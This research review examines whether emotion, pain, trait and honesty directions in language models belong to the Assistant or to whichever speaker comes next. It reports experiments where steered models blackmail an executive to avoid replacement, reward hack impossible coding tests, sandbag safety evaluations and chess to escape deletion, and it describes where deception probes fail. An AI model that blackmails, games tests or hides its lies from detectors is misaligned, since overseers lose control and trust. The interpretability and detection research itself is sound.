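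The vectors from the short stories resemble the present-speaker vectors more than the other-speaker vectors. On a separate set of messages, the story and present-speaker vectors shared about two-thirds of their variation on average, though they agreed much less for "calm" and "loving". This is some evidence against a strictly speaker-relative interpretation, because the narrator of a third-person story is not the one with the emotion. But it is hard to interpret, because the researchers call these third-person stories even though their prompt asked for a mix of first- and third-person narration, and even a third-person narrator often takes on the main character's mood. Stories in which a cheerful narrator describes someone else's grief would be a better test.

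### The other speaker's emotion and one's own reaction

The other-speaker vectors seem to include how the present speaker would react. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" were those for sorry, guilty and docile, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.36. Adding the "other speaker is angry" vector also made the Assistant apologise. For "the other speaker is afraid", the closest present-speaker vector was valiant, but paranoid and afraid were also among the closest, which suggests that the present speaker shares some of the fear as well as feeling an urge to protect.

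Across all the emotions, intense states in one speaker tended to go with milder ones in the other (correlation −0.47). Pleasantness showed no such relationship. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to balance a conversation, as people do when they speak calmly to someone who is upset. They also warn that the pattern might come from the dialogues used. They assigned the emotions at random, but the model may have written more convincing dialogues when the two emotions made a natural pair.

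The reactions make it harder to interpret the finding that the two sets of vectors are nearly perpendicular. If the vector for another person's anger contains both the general concept of anger and a readiness to apologise, which points away from anger, the two parts could cancel in its cosine similarity with the vector for the present speaker's anger. The matching vectors for the Assistant and the user are therefore strong evidence against an Assistant-specific direction for emotions, but the low cosine similarity is weaker evidence against a general concept.

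### A lasting state that the researchers could not find

The vectors discussed so far track emotions that are relevant at the moment. A disposition should persist even when it isn't relevant, as an honest person is still honest while discussing the weather. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that would represent a character's emotion on every token, even where the emotion didn't affect the text.

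The researchers generated examples that begin by stating how a character feels. The character then shows the emotion, hides it, chats about something neutral, writes a story whose characters feel something else, or discusses another person's feelings. They trained a single probe on all five kinds of example to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. On new examples, the probe was right 71% of the time when the character showed the emotion, 76% when the character hid it and 39% when the conversation was neutral, compared with about 7% for guessing.

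The probe's apparent success did not carry over to ordinary documents. The passages that activated it most had little emotional content, and even these activated it only weakly. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated examples. Those examples also made the task easier because the opening named the emotion and the model could attend to it later.

The failed search does not show that language models have no lasting emotional states. A single direction might not capture such a state. Or the model might store the state at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when it becomes relevant. For example, it could look up an earlier mention of a bereavement when needed, without representing grief at every token.

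Sofroniew and colleagues also found directions for emotions that a situation calls for but the speaker does not show. The direction for unexpressed anger is active when someone insists "I am not angry" and when the Assistant replies calmly to insults. It has very low cosine similarity with the ordinary anger vector. The researchers interpret it as representing the deflection of anger rather than anger that the speaker feels underneath.

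The Assistant could still have a stable emotional character without a lasting emotional state or directions of its own. The researchers used the same vectors to take readings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, at the colon before the reply. Post-training increased the readings for emotions such as brooding, reflective and gloomy, and reduced them for playful, enthusiastic and spiteful. The changes were similar for neutral and distressing questions, with a correlation of 0.90. If the vectors mean the same thing in both versions of the model, as this comparison assumes, post-training changed which shared emotion directions become active when the Assistant speaks. A disposition of the Assistant would then lie in whatever activates a direction, which a steering vector would bypass by adding the direction itself.

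### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

*The Pain Axis* seems to reach a different result. It covers 25 open models, 11 of which were only pretrained. To find a direction for pain, the researchers took the average activity for sentences about five kinds of pain, including grief and humiliation, and subtracted the average for five kinds of comparison sentence, including fear, negative emotion and harmless bodily sensations. They did this once with sentences built on a rigid template and once with freer ones, then averaged the scores from the two directions.

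They then took readings in 420 short conversations when the model was about to reply. In 220 of these, the user mistreats the model, for example by insulting it, repeatedly rejecting its work, or gaslighting it. In another 100, the user describes their own suffering, and the remaining 100 are neutral. The researchers standardised the scores within each model, so 0 is that model's average over all the conversations and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

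| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | User's suffering | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |

On the pain direction, harm to the model scored higher than the user's suffering in all 25 models, as the Assistant-specific reading predicts. The direction responds to harm to the Assistant, but the user's suffering scores below neutral. If the direction represented a general concept of pain, it should also respond to the user's physical pain, but conversations about that scored −1.43, the lowest of all 21 categories and lower than casual chat.

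Fear and negative emotion rise in both situations, and slightly more for the user's suffering. This doesn't necessarily mean they are general concepts, because the Assistant has reason to be alarmed when a user is in danger. In Claude, the "terrified" vector also rose at the colon after the message about the overdose. These readings may reflect the next speaker's fear for the user.

The very low score for the user's suffering may also depend on the coming reply. The researchers found "fear", "concern", "calm" and "relaxed" among the words that the pain direction makes less likely. A speaker about to comfort someone is concerned for them, which could lower the score regardless of what the model represents about pain. The response-policy reading could therefore explain part of the gap.

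### Controls for wording, person and target

The two kinds of conversation differ in vocabulary, so the researchers checked whether word choice alone could produce the gap. They built pain directions in the same way from four sets of word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. These directions distinguished painful sentences from the comparison sentences fairly well. But the gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering ranged only from −0.44 to +0.30 with the embeddings, compared with 1.03 in the language models. In the language models, sentences about pain also scored much lower in the third person than in the first (−0.07 against +0.84), while three of the four embedding sets showed little or no drop.

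To test whether grammatical person explains the gap, the researchers wrote 60 messages that address the model as "you" but offer praise, compassion or validation. These messages averaged −0.03, compared with +0.43 for harmful messages and −0.35 for neutral conversations. The kind messages scored 0.32 above neutral, about two-fifths of the 0.78 rise for harmful ones, so about that share of the response to mistreatment might come from the user talking to the model about itself, whether kindly or not.

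In the third control, users aim the abuse at themselves. For insults, the pain score fell from +0.58 to +0.12, and the fear score fell by less than half as much. In 19 of the 60 pairs, the rewriting changed more than the target of the abuse. Excluding those pairs reduced the average drop across insults and the two other kinds of abuse from 0.45 to 0.39. A user who calls themselves an idiot may also seem to be suffering, which would lower the score for a different reason. Even so, these controls together make it unlikely that the direction responds only to hostile language.

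### Swapping the roles

The role swap test is meant to separate the Assistant from the next speaker, which none of these controls does. The researchers first rewrote 159 of the 220 harm scenarios so that they could apply to anyone, since a threat of shutdown makes little sense against a human. Then they gave every line to the assistant and took the reading at the point where the user was about to reply.

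| Condition | Harm to the one about to reply | Other speaker's suffering | Neutral | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 | 1.03 |
| Rewritten to fit anyone | +0.45 | −0.62 | −0.36 | 1.07 |
| Roles swapped | +0.46 | −0.52 | −0.48 | 0.98 |
| Lines in a book | +0.24 | −0.30 | −0.24 | 0.55 |

With the roles swapped, the Assistant insults the user or describes its own grief. The pain direction scores +0.46 when the Assistant mistreats the user and −0.52 when the Assistant suffers, and the order is the same in all 25 models. The direction responds to harm to whoever speaks next, as the speaker-relative reading predicts. A direction for the Assistant's own pain would respond to the grief and not to the insults.

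Standardised scores can hide a change in size, because the researchers rescale each condition separately. They therefore also compared the gaps before rescaling:

gap ratio = (harm − suffering, in the test) / (harm − suffering, in the baseline)

For the swap, the median ratio was 0.77, so an Assistant-specific part could account for up to about a quarter of the gap. Much of the shrinkage may instead come from reading activity at the user's position, since a random direction had an even lower ratio of 0.64. This comparison is rough because the random direction had only a small gap to begin with.

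The swap leaves at least two other possibilities open. First, the pain representation could belong to the network and not to any character. It could then survive the swap too, because the network produces or predicts every turn, including the user's. Second, the direction might follow the person whom the last message addresses, who in a two-party conversation is always the next to reply. A three-party conversation could separate the addressee from the next speaker if one party insulted the second and the third replied.

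The pretrained models are a separate reason to doubt that the pain direction depends on the Assistant. They have had no post-training to give them a default character, but they show the same ordering as the chat models before and after the swap.

### Assigned characters and the fiction frame

The researchers also changed who the next speaker was. They removed the chat template, labelled the parties Speaker 1 and Speaker 2, and had Speaker 2 introduce itself as one of nine characters, including the model itself, Marie Curie, a talking teapot and a masochist. Harm scored between +0.57 and +0.60 for all nine. Threats that only an AI could face, such as shutdown, scored about 0.09 lower when the character was not an AI. This small drop appeared in 16 of the 25 models.

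These results are consistent with a direction that tracks the next speaker, whoever that is, but the researchers do not conclude from them whether it tracks the model, the Assistant or the assigned character. A one-line introduction may not be enough to make a model take on an identity. Pretrained models often got stuck repeating lines such as "I am Maria". Among chat models' replies that revealed an identity, 92% kept to the introduction when it used the model's own name, but only 57% did when it described the masochist. These labels also depended on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions. If the model never became the masochist, the masochist's score can't show whether character matters. Fine-tuning a model to be someone else would be a stronger test.

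In the last test, each conversation becomes an exchange between two characters in a book the user is writing, so the model is neither the target nor the character who would answer. Before rescaling, the gap fell to 0.22 of its original size, while the overall spread of scores fell only to between 0.50 and 0.58 of its usual size. The standardised gap is larger, at 0.55, because standardising partly corrects for the smaller spread. The remaining gap could reflect a general concept of pain, or the model could be partly adopting a character's point of view.

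The fiction result is weaker than it appears, because a random direction kept just 0.14 of its gap. It also does not conflict with the finding that emotion vectors worked as well on dialogue inside a story as on ordinary conversation, because Sofroniew and colleagues measured those vectors on the characters' words, while the pain readings come from the point where the Assistant is about to answer the writer, whom nobody has hurt.

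### From emotions and pain to traits

The emotion study shows that a vector extracted only from the Assistant's words isn't necessarily specific to the Assistant. The same vector also appears on the user's words when the user has the emotion. A persona vector for evil or sycophancy comes only from the Assistant's answers, so the evidence doesn't support calling it the Assistant's own trait until someone runs the same comparison. Sofroniew and colleagues expect many of their findings to hold for other concepts, but they tested only emotions.

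Pain and fear behaved differently in the same models and the same conversations, so a result for one state may not extend to another, let alone to a trait. The timing should also differ for cruelty, because it is something a person does rather than something that happens to them, as pain is. When a user insults the Assistant, the pain direction should be active just before the Assistant's reply, but a speaker-relative direction for cruelty should be active during the insult itself. Measuring a cruelty vector only just before the Assistant's reply would miss that activation.

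Emotions may also be unusually easy for a model to share between characters, because everyone in a novel has them and readers need to follow them all. By contrast, Danilov and colleagues' features for the Assistant's habits were mostly absent from stories, and Gilg and colleagues' preference probes barely transferred to a sadistic version of the model. Honesty could be like emotions, since characters in stories often lie and tell the truth. Sycophancy seems more likely to depend on the role of answering somebody.

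## What steering changes: own actions, views of others, or both

Measuring a model's activations shows when a direction is active, but not what the model uses it for. Steering can help show how the model uses the direction. For example, researchers can test whether a vector that makes the Assistant crueller also makes it judge strangers as crueller. Few experiments have measured both effects, so most of the evidence covers only one.

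### The crossed test

A crossed test uses two vectors, one from examples in which the model itself has a trait and one from examples in which somebody else has it. Researchers add each vector separately and measure both the model's own behavior and what it predicts or says about another party.

Suppose a model has $100 and may give any part of it to a stranger. Without steering it gives $20, and it predicts that a stranger in the same position would give it $30. Steering then produces these changes (the numbers are invented):

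| Vector added | Change in what the model gives | Change in what it expects to receive |
|---|---|---|
| Own generosity | +$30 | +$12 |
| Other's generosity | +$6 | +$24 |

Each vector mostly affects the matching measurement, with some spillover. But one vector may simply be stronger than the other, or giving may be easier to shift than predicting. A ratio of products allows for both problems:

(30 × 24) / (12 × 6) = 720/72 = 10

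If effects grow in proportion to strength, doubling the first vector's strength doubles both 30 and 12, and the ratio stays at 10. The ratio also stays at 10 if predictions become twice as easy to shift, because 12 and 24 both double. Two vectors that contained only the general trait could differ only in strength, so their ratio would be 1. A ratio well above 1 therefore indicates that the model treats its own generosity and other people's as at least partly separate.

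The correction matters because some behaviours change more easily than others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that how much a behaviour changes depends largely on that behaviour, regardless of which behaviour researchers are trying to steer. The direction of the change depends on both the behaviour being measured and the one being steered.

A generosity vector might raise the model's prediction of how much a stranger will give only because it pushes the model towards larger numbers. Researchers can check this by asking how much the stranger will keep. If the vector makes the model expect more generosity, this answer should be lower than it is without steering.

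A stricter check is whether the model acts on the changed expectation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) distinguishes steering that changes a state the model later uses from steering that only biases it towards a certain output. The researchers trained models to write out each successive state of a system with known rules, then altered the internal representation of one state without changing the written text. The models applied the next rule to the altered state, and changing that rule changed the result accordingly. The study cautions that steering can change behaviour without working this way.

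Economic games allow a similar check for traits. In the trust game, a player sends some of their $100 to another player, the amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return. A player who expects to get back a quarter of the tripled amount expects to lose 25 cents on each dollar sent, while one who expects half expects to gain 50 cents. Expecting generosity therefore gives even a selfish player a reason to send more in the trust game, but not in the dictator game, where the other player makes no decision. A vector that only makes the model expect more generosity from others should raise what it sends in the trust game without changing what it gives in the dictator game, whereas a vector for its own generosity should raise both.

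The two vectors should even have opposite effects in a fishing game where the stock collapses if the players' total catch exceeds 100. A more generous model would take fewer fish, but one that expects the other player to take less could safely take more.

### Altruism and expected altruism

Sun and Zhang come closest to running a crossed test. They had Qwen 2.5-7B play six games, including the three above, while they added or subtracted their altruism vector. In the dictator game, the average gift rose from $15 to $55 as the strength increased from 0 to 3. The model's explanations also changed, with "kind" appearing about once per answer at strength 3 and almost never without steering, and "utility" appearing 1.5 times per answer at strength −3 and almost never at 3. Subtracting the vector had weaker effects on giving, and beyond a strength of −2 it made the model more generous in two of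 the games.

Sun and Zhang also extracted a vector for expected altruism from instructions to be optimistic or sceptical about other people's generosity. They then rewrote the games so that the model had to predict what the other player would give it. The expected-altruism vector moved these predictions more than the altruism vector did, and in the intended direction. Vectors for forgiveness and expected forgiveness gave a similar result.

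This suggests that the model represents its own altruism partly separately from other people's. But the comparison covers only predictions. We can't calculate the ratio above without knowing how the expected-altruism vector affects the model's own giving, and the vector may move predictions more only because it is stronger. The difference between deciding and predicting may also explain some of the separation.

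The altruism vector is also less about the model itself than its name suggests, because some of the instructions used to create it tell the model to recommend self-sacrifice to whoever is taking the action. The vector may therefore partly represent how people in general should behave, which could explain some of its effect on predictions.

Steering can affect what the model says differently from what it does. In a game where the model decides how much to pay someone it has harmed, raising the strength from 0 to 5 tripled its altruism ratings but increased the payment by only half. In trust games where the other player had previously kept everything, the judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving as the strength of the forgiveness vector increased, but the model sent less money. It typically sent about $30 and described this as a careful way to rebuild trust. A crossed test based only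 on ratings of the text would have shown the model becoming more forgiving and missed the fall in the amount it sent.

These results come from one small model playing one-shot games with anonymous partners. GPT-4.1-mini helped select the examples for the vectors, rated the answers and extracted the decisions, so any bias it has could affect every stage. The increase in giving is large and easy to measure, but the separation between self and other is more tentative.

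### Other people's emotions and the Assistant's conduct

Sofroniew and colleagues provide stronger evidence that vectors about others can change the Assistant. They took emotion vectors from stories about fictional characters and added them while Claude Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an AI system that reads a company's email. Alex learns that the company is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair.

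| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |

In each case, the added vector was 5% as long as the average residual stream at that layer (a strength of 0.05). The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the final one identified the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

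The same two vectors changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model could admit this or reward hack, which means getting a good score without doing what the task intends. One task asked for a function that sums a list of numbers impossibly fast. The model could pass by noticing that the test lists were evenly spaced and using a formula that gives wrong answers for many other lists. Across the tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% with "desperate" subtracted at a strength of 0.1 to about 70% with it added. The same change with "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

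These vectors change the model's actions as well as its emotional language. In the list-summing task, a model steered with "desperate" cheated while its text showed no clear sign of desperation. Subtracting "calm" also led to cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone can't explain the blackmail results. Steering toward anger increased blackmail at low strengths, but at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage over Kyle.

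The experiments show that a representation drawn from depictions of other people can change what the Assistant does. A vector can therefore control the Assistant's behavior without being specific to the Assistant.

The experiments do not show whether the vectors change how the model sees others, because Sofroniew and colleagues did not ask the steered model how desperate Kyle was. In one steered run, the model reasoned that it was "about to be permanently destroyed in minutes" and that Kyle's affair made him vulnerable. Even without steering, the "desperate" vector is active on the email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair secret. Steering could therefore have made the model act more like a threatened person, or made it see Kyle as easier to pressure. Adding the vector only to Kyle's emails, and then only to the Assistant's own words, would help separate these effects.

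A single example hints that an emotion vector can change how the Assistant judges someone else. In a test of sycophancy, a user said their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered Assistant explained this as coincidence, but with "calm" subtracted it told the user they were having a mental breakdown. However, the Assistant's own alarm could have produced that diagnosis.

### Adding a vector to someone or something else

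What a vector is about depends partly on where researchers add it. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude which of two activities it would prefer, across many pairs, and added an emotion vector only to the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' Elo scores, a measure of how often the model chose them, by an average of 212 points, while "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with another would now win about 77% of them with the "blissful" vector and 15% with "hostile". When added to the description of an activity, the vectors seem to work as an evaluation of that activity.

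There is direct evidence that steering can also change a model's judgment of another person. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), researchers added emotion vectors derived from images to the tokens that represented a picture of a face. On two sets of pictures, the model's log-probability for the matching emotion rose by about 5, which makes the emotion roughly 150 times as probable if the logarithms are natural. The average probability of the other emotions fell, and control vectors had little effect. However, the vectors came from other people's faces, and the experiment did not measure the model's own conduct.

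Fiction is a less clear case. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues added an "evil" vector, a story about a person who discovers a flaw in a system became one about a man eager to "wreak havoc on the entire world". The vector evidently affects how the model portrays others, but when the model is writing the story, portraying a villain and producing villainous text are the same act. A more informative test would be to give the steered model a finished story and ask how cruel the character is.

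### One preference vector, several characters

Gilg and colleagues tested how well a probe trained on the Assistant's task preferences predicts other characters' preferences. They gave every task a utility score based on each character's choices between pairs of tasks, then compared these scores with the probe's predictions while the model played that character.

The evil character is the most useful case because its preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.146), yet a probe trained on the Assistant's preferences predicted them with a positive correlation of 0.243. A probe that registered only what the Assistant likes should have done no better than −0.146. In every pairing of seven characters, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than the similarity between their preferences would suggest.

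But transfer was far from complete. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil character's preferences (0.243² ≈ 0.06), compared with about 75% for the probe's correlation of 0.867 on the Assistant. The probes also remained biased towards the character they were trained on.

The Assistant's preference vector transferred to other characters much better for steering than for prediction. In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers added the vector to the description of one task and subtracted it from the description of the other. Across six characters, moving from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive raised the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%. Steering could also make a character choose against its own instructions, so the vector does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt.

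In this experiment, the character whose preferences changed was always the one making the choice, so the result fits the speaker-relative reading. It doesn't show how the vector affects the Assistant's view of someone else's preferences. Researchers could test this by keeping the Assistant as the speaker, adding the vector to a task and asking which task a stranger would pick. If the vector represents the task as good in general, the prediction should shift along with the Assistant's own choice. The prediction should change much less if the vector represents what the Assistant wants, unless the Assistant assumes that strangers share its tastes.

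The steering result may also depend on the model. The same method produced no comparable effect in Qwen-3.5-122B, the larger model in which probes barely transferred between the Assistant and a version trained to be a sadist. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model might represent different characters' preferences with shared directions, while a larger one uses separate directions. Qwen's different architecture could also explain the difference.

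### Reports about another model's thoughts

Steering can also change what a model says about others when it has no information about them. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) told two large open models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activity, then asked whether they detected one. The thoughts were steering vectors for words such as "bread". Neither model ever claimed to detect anything without steering, but when steered, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect a thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer.

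As a control, the researchers showed the steered model a transcript of the same conversation with a different model and asked whether that model had received a thought. The transcript contained no evidence either way, yet at many layers the steered model answered yes about the other model as often as about itself.

Lederman and Mahowald favour the explanation that steering makes the model more likely to say yes to questions in this format. This is simpler than the other possible reading, that the model uses a representation shared between self and other, registers that something is odd, and attributes it to whomever the question is about. Steering rarely made the model more likely to say yes to plain factual questions. But at one layer and strength, Qwen said it could feel hands in 29% of its coherent answers and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%.

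At some layers, the model claimed to detect thoughts in itself more often than in the other model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states, but further tests made them less confident. The question about the other model was much longer, and when they made the question about the model itself equally long, the rate of claimed detection fell to a similar level. When they wrote a short question about another model, claims of detection rose sharply but often stayed below the rate for the model itself. Some of the gap may therefore be real, but it is sensitive to wording.

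The crossed test has the same problem. If adding a cruelty vector makes a model say "yes, I would hurt someone" and "yes, this stranger would hurt someone", both answers could come from a tendency to agree. To check for this, researchers should include questions for which "no" is the cruel answer, and absurd questions in the same format. Questions about self and other should also match in length and format.

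### Five labels and one change in conduct

Agreement between vectors can mislead in a different way, because they may change the same behaviour for reasons unrelated to their labels. The five vectors in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* illustrate this. The study measured each vector's effect on five aspects of how an AI agent used its tools. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

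| Vector | Effect on its own trait's measure | Effect on the autonomy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | +0.94 |
| Tool use | +0.62 | +0.68 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | +1.29 |
| Risk | +0.40 | +1.29 |
| Deference | −0.52 | +0.52 |

The persistence vector made the model less persistent, while all five vectors increased the autonomy score. The study attributes this shared increase to a single disposition to act without asking the user. Yet the vectors were almost perpendicular, with no cosine similarity above 0.09. Most of these cosines are hard to interpret because the vectors came from several layers, but the tool-use and risk vectors came from the same layer and had a cosine of only −0.065.

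The case for a single disposition is weaker for the risk and persistence vectors, which mostly suppressed activity. With the risk vector, the model used no tools in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering. The autonomy measure counts a run as autonomous whenever the model asks the user nothing, even if it does nothing else. The other three vectors made the model act more, but in different ways. Nearly half of the tool calls under the autonomy vector ran code, whereas 88% of those under the tool-use vector were web searches. So the labels partly describe what the vectors do, even though one broad effect dominates. All the results come from one model and 50 scenarios per condition.

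The study also found that the autonomy vector had a detectable effect when added only while the model read the prompt, but not when added only while the model was writing. So a change in conduct may begin with how the model interprets the request, including what it infers about the user, and measuring only the final action would miss this.

In a crossed test, an "own cruelty" vector and an "other's cruelty" vector could both make the Assistant harsher without sharing any concept of cruelty. If vectors for unrelated traits make the Assistant equally harsh, we can infer little from the two cruelty vectors' similar effects about whose cruelty they represent.

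## Honesty: truth, lying and other people's lies

We need to know what an honesty vector tracks before we can ask whose honesty it represents. It might track whether a statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, whether the speaker means to deceive anyone, or whether the text is about deception. These tend to change together in an ordinary lie, so a vector built from ordinary lies could track any of them.

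### Four meanings of an honesty direction

Each sentence in this table differs from a plain honest statement in just one way:

| Sentence | True? | Does the speaker believe it? | Does the speaker mean to deceive? | About deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medieval astronomer: "The Sun goes round the Earth." | No | Yes | No | No |
| An actor who rejects evolution, playing Darwin: "Species change over time." | Yes | No | No | No |
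| A cashier who robbed the till yesterday: "I took nothing from the till today." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A bank's website: "Con artists sometimes pose as our staff." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Most research on lie detection tries to detect whether speakers believe what they say. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. The actor's line counts, even though it is true, but the cashier's does not. They count a model as believing something if the conversation clearly states it, if the model reliably says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if the model could only have done well in training by learning it.

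### What the pretend-to-be-honest contrast can pick up

Zou and colleagues' honesty vector comes from statements that the model processes after a prompt to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used this contrast to train a linear probe to detect deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probe learns to tell which of the two prompts came before a statement. The training data leaves out each statement's last five tokens, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the words that make the statement true or false.

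This design prevents the probe from just learning which statements are true. But the two prompts still differ in the character's intentions, in whether they mention deception, and in what the model must do to follow them. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and token positions, and the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked. They conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive, but this result doesn't show which difference between the prompts matters.

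Honesty probes may instead be tracking obedience. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, gave Llama 3.3 70B sums such as 7 + 6 and asked for the answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is correct but ignores the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random honest or correct example above a random dishonest or incorrect one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means that the probe gets every pair backwards. Zou's method scored 0.07 and Goldowsky-Dill's version 0.17, so both seem to track obedience rather than honesty. A probe they trained partly on examples with orders to give false answers scored 1.00, which is less surprising because they designed its training to separate truth from obedience.

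Spontaneous lies, which no instruction asks for, are also a useful check because a detector can't identify them from the instruction. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that one lie detector scored 0.90 to 1.00 at separating instructed lies from truthful answers, but 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous lies. The test set contained few spontaneous lies (122 of 2,928 for the larger model), so they hardly affected the overall score of 0.98.

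### Deception probes on more realistic lies

Goldowsky-Dill's probe nevertheless worked well outside its simple training examples. According to Natarajan and colleagues, its AUROC was above 0.96 when a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a probe on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to either tell the truth or deceive someone.

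Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the released code set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies whole answers by their average score. After they corrected the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, the share of lies the probe caught on a role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROCs don't depend on a threshold, so this correction doesn't affect them.

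The probe also sometimes fires on honest answers, and later work found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists deception-related scenarios among what probes have learned to detect instead of lies. At least part of the signal therefore seems to reflect what the text is about. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues emphasised that such probes are not yet robust enough to be a standalone defence.

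### Liars' Bench and lies about oneself

In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kretschmar and colleagues collected 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models produced. Across the seven datasets, models lie because they are instructed to, because they are avoiding helping with something harmful, or because they learned to lie through fine-tuning. The datasets also vary whether the lie is about the world or about the model. When asked a hazardous question, for example, a model may give a wrong answer (a lie about the world) or deny knowing the answer (a lie about itself).

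Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions were near chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. They did worst when Llama 3.3 70B denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. At the layer the benchmark used, the AUROC was 0.12, so the probe scored the honest answer as more dishonest in about 88% of pairs of honest and dishonest answers.

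Wording probably accounts for much of this. Of the 139 lies in Llama's version of this dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, so Al Zami and colleagues could rank lies above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916 just by checking whether the reply was a denial. A probe that treats "I do not know" as honest would rank most of these lies below the honest answers.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama gave this reply falsely 78 times and honestly 112 times. They computed directions from the difference in means between deceptive and honest characters that the models played. For Llama and Qwen, these directions separated the false denials from the honest ones no better than random directions did. The deceptive characters in the original set all lied by controlling what they disclosed. In a small test, steering with this kind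 of direction also made a model less likely to disclose a hidden fact. The direction may therefore encode secretiveness, or a policy of withholding, more than lying.

Al Zami and colleagues got better results with a different kind of direction. They had Claude Opus write 60 questions that a large model can answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. They inserted the same denials after both sets and used the difference in means as the direction. It separated false denials from identically worded honest ones in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. The two sets of questions also differ in topic and form, enough for a text classifier to tell them apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

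This direction represents whether the model knows the answer, which bears on honesty because a model that denies knowing is lying only if it does know. It is not really an honesty direction, though, so it might misclassify what other people say. If a user says "I don't know the capital of Mongolia", the model knows the answer but the user may not, so a direction that tracks the model's knowledge would classify the statement as a lie even if it were true. Nobody seems to have tested this.

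Some answers labelled as lies may also be honest, because the answer marked as correct may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the hazardous questions that Llama had apparently answered wrongly on purpose. The check contradicted the marked answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

### Training on half the lie types

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on lies that models produce themselves would help. The researchers, working with Anthropic, collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, many of which put a model's goals in conflict. In one, a model that faces deletion if its chess rating rises too high picks a worse move than it otherwise would. The researchers identified lies by asking a question neutrally, asking it again under pressure and looking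 for a contradiction. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them.

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half the lie types and testing on the rest. Each detector is a whole model answering a question, not a probe reading activations. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning. Training on a model's false claims that it couldn't do something with ASCII text helped detect deliberate losses at chess, where the model also claims it can't do something. But training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The detectors seem to have learned what each kind of lie looks like more than anything lies have in common.

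Before any fine-tuning, models of every size did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" This suggests that a model can judge its own lie as an outside reader would, without access to whatever produced it. However, the simplest version of the direct question required a single-letter answer, while the third-person version allowed an explanation and a score out of 100. The change from "you" to "the AI" may therefore not explain the whole gap.

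### Strategy or reflex?

Hopkins and colleagues also suspect that some of their examples weren't really lies, an objection that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) had raised in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Smith and colleagues consider strategic deception the most important kind to detect. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because the player acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. A stick insect fools predators without trying to, and a dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet because whining has got it outside to play before, but neither is strategic deception.

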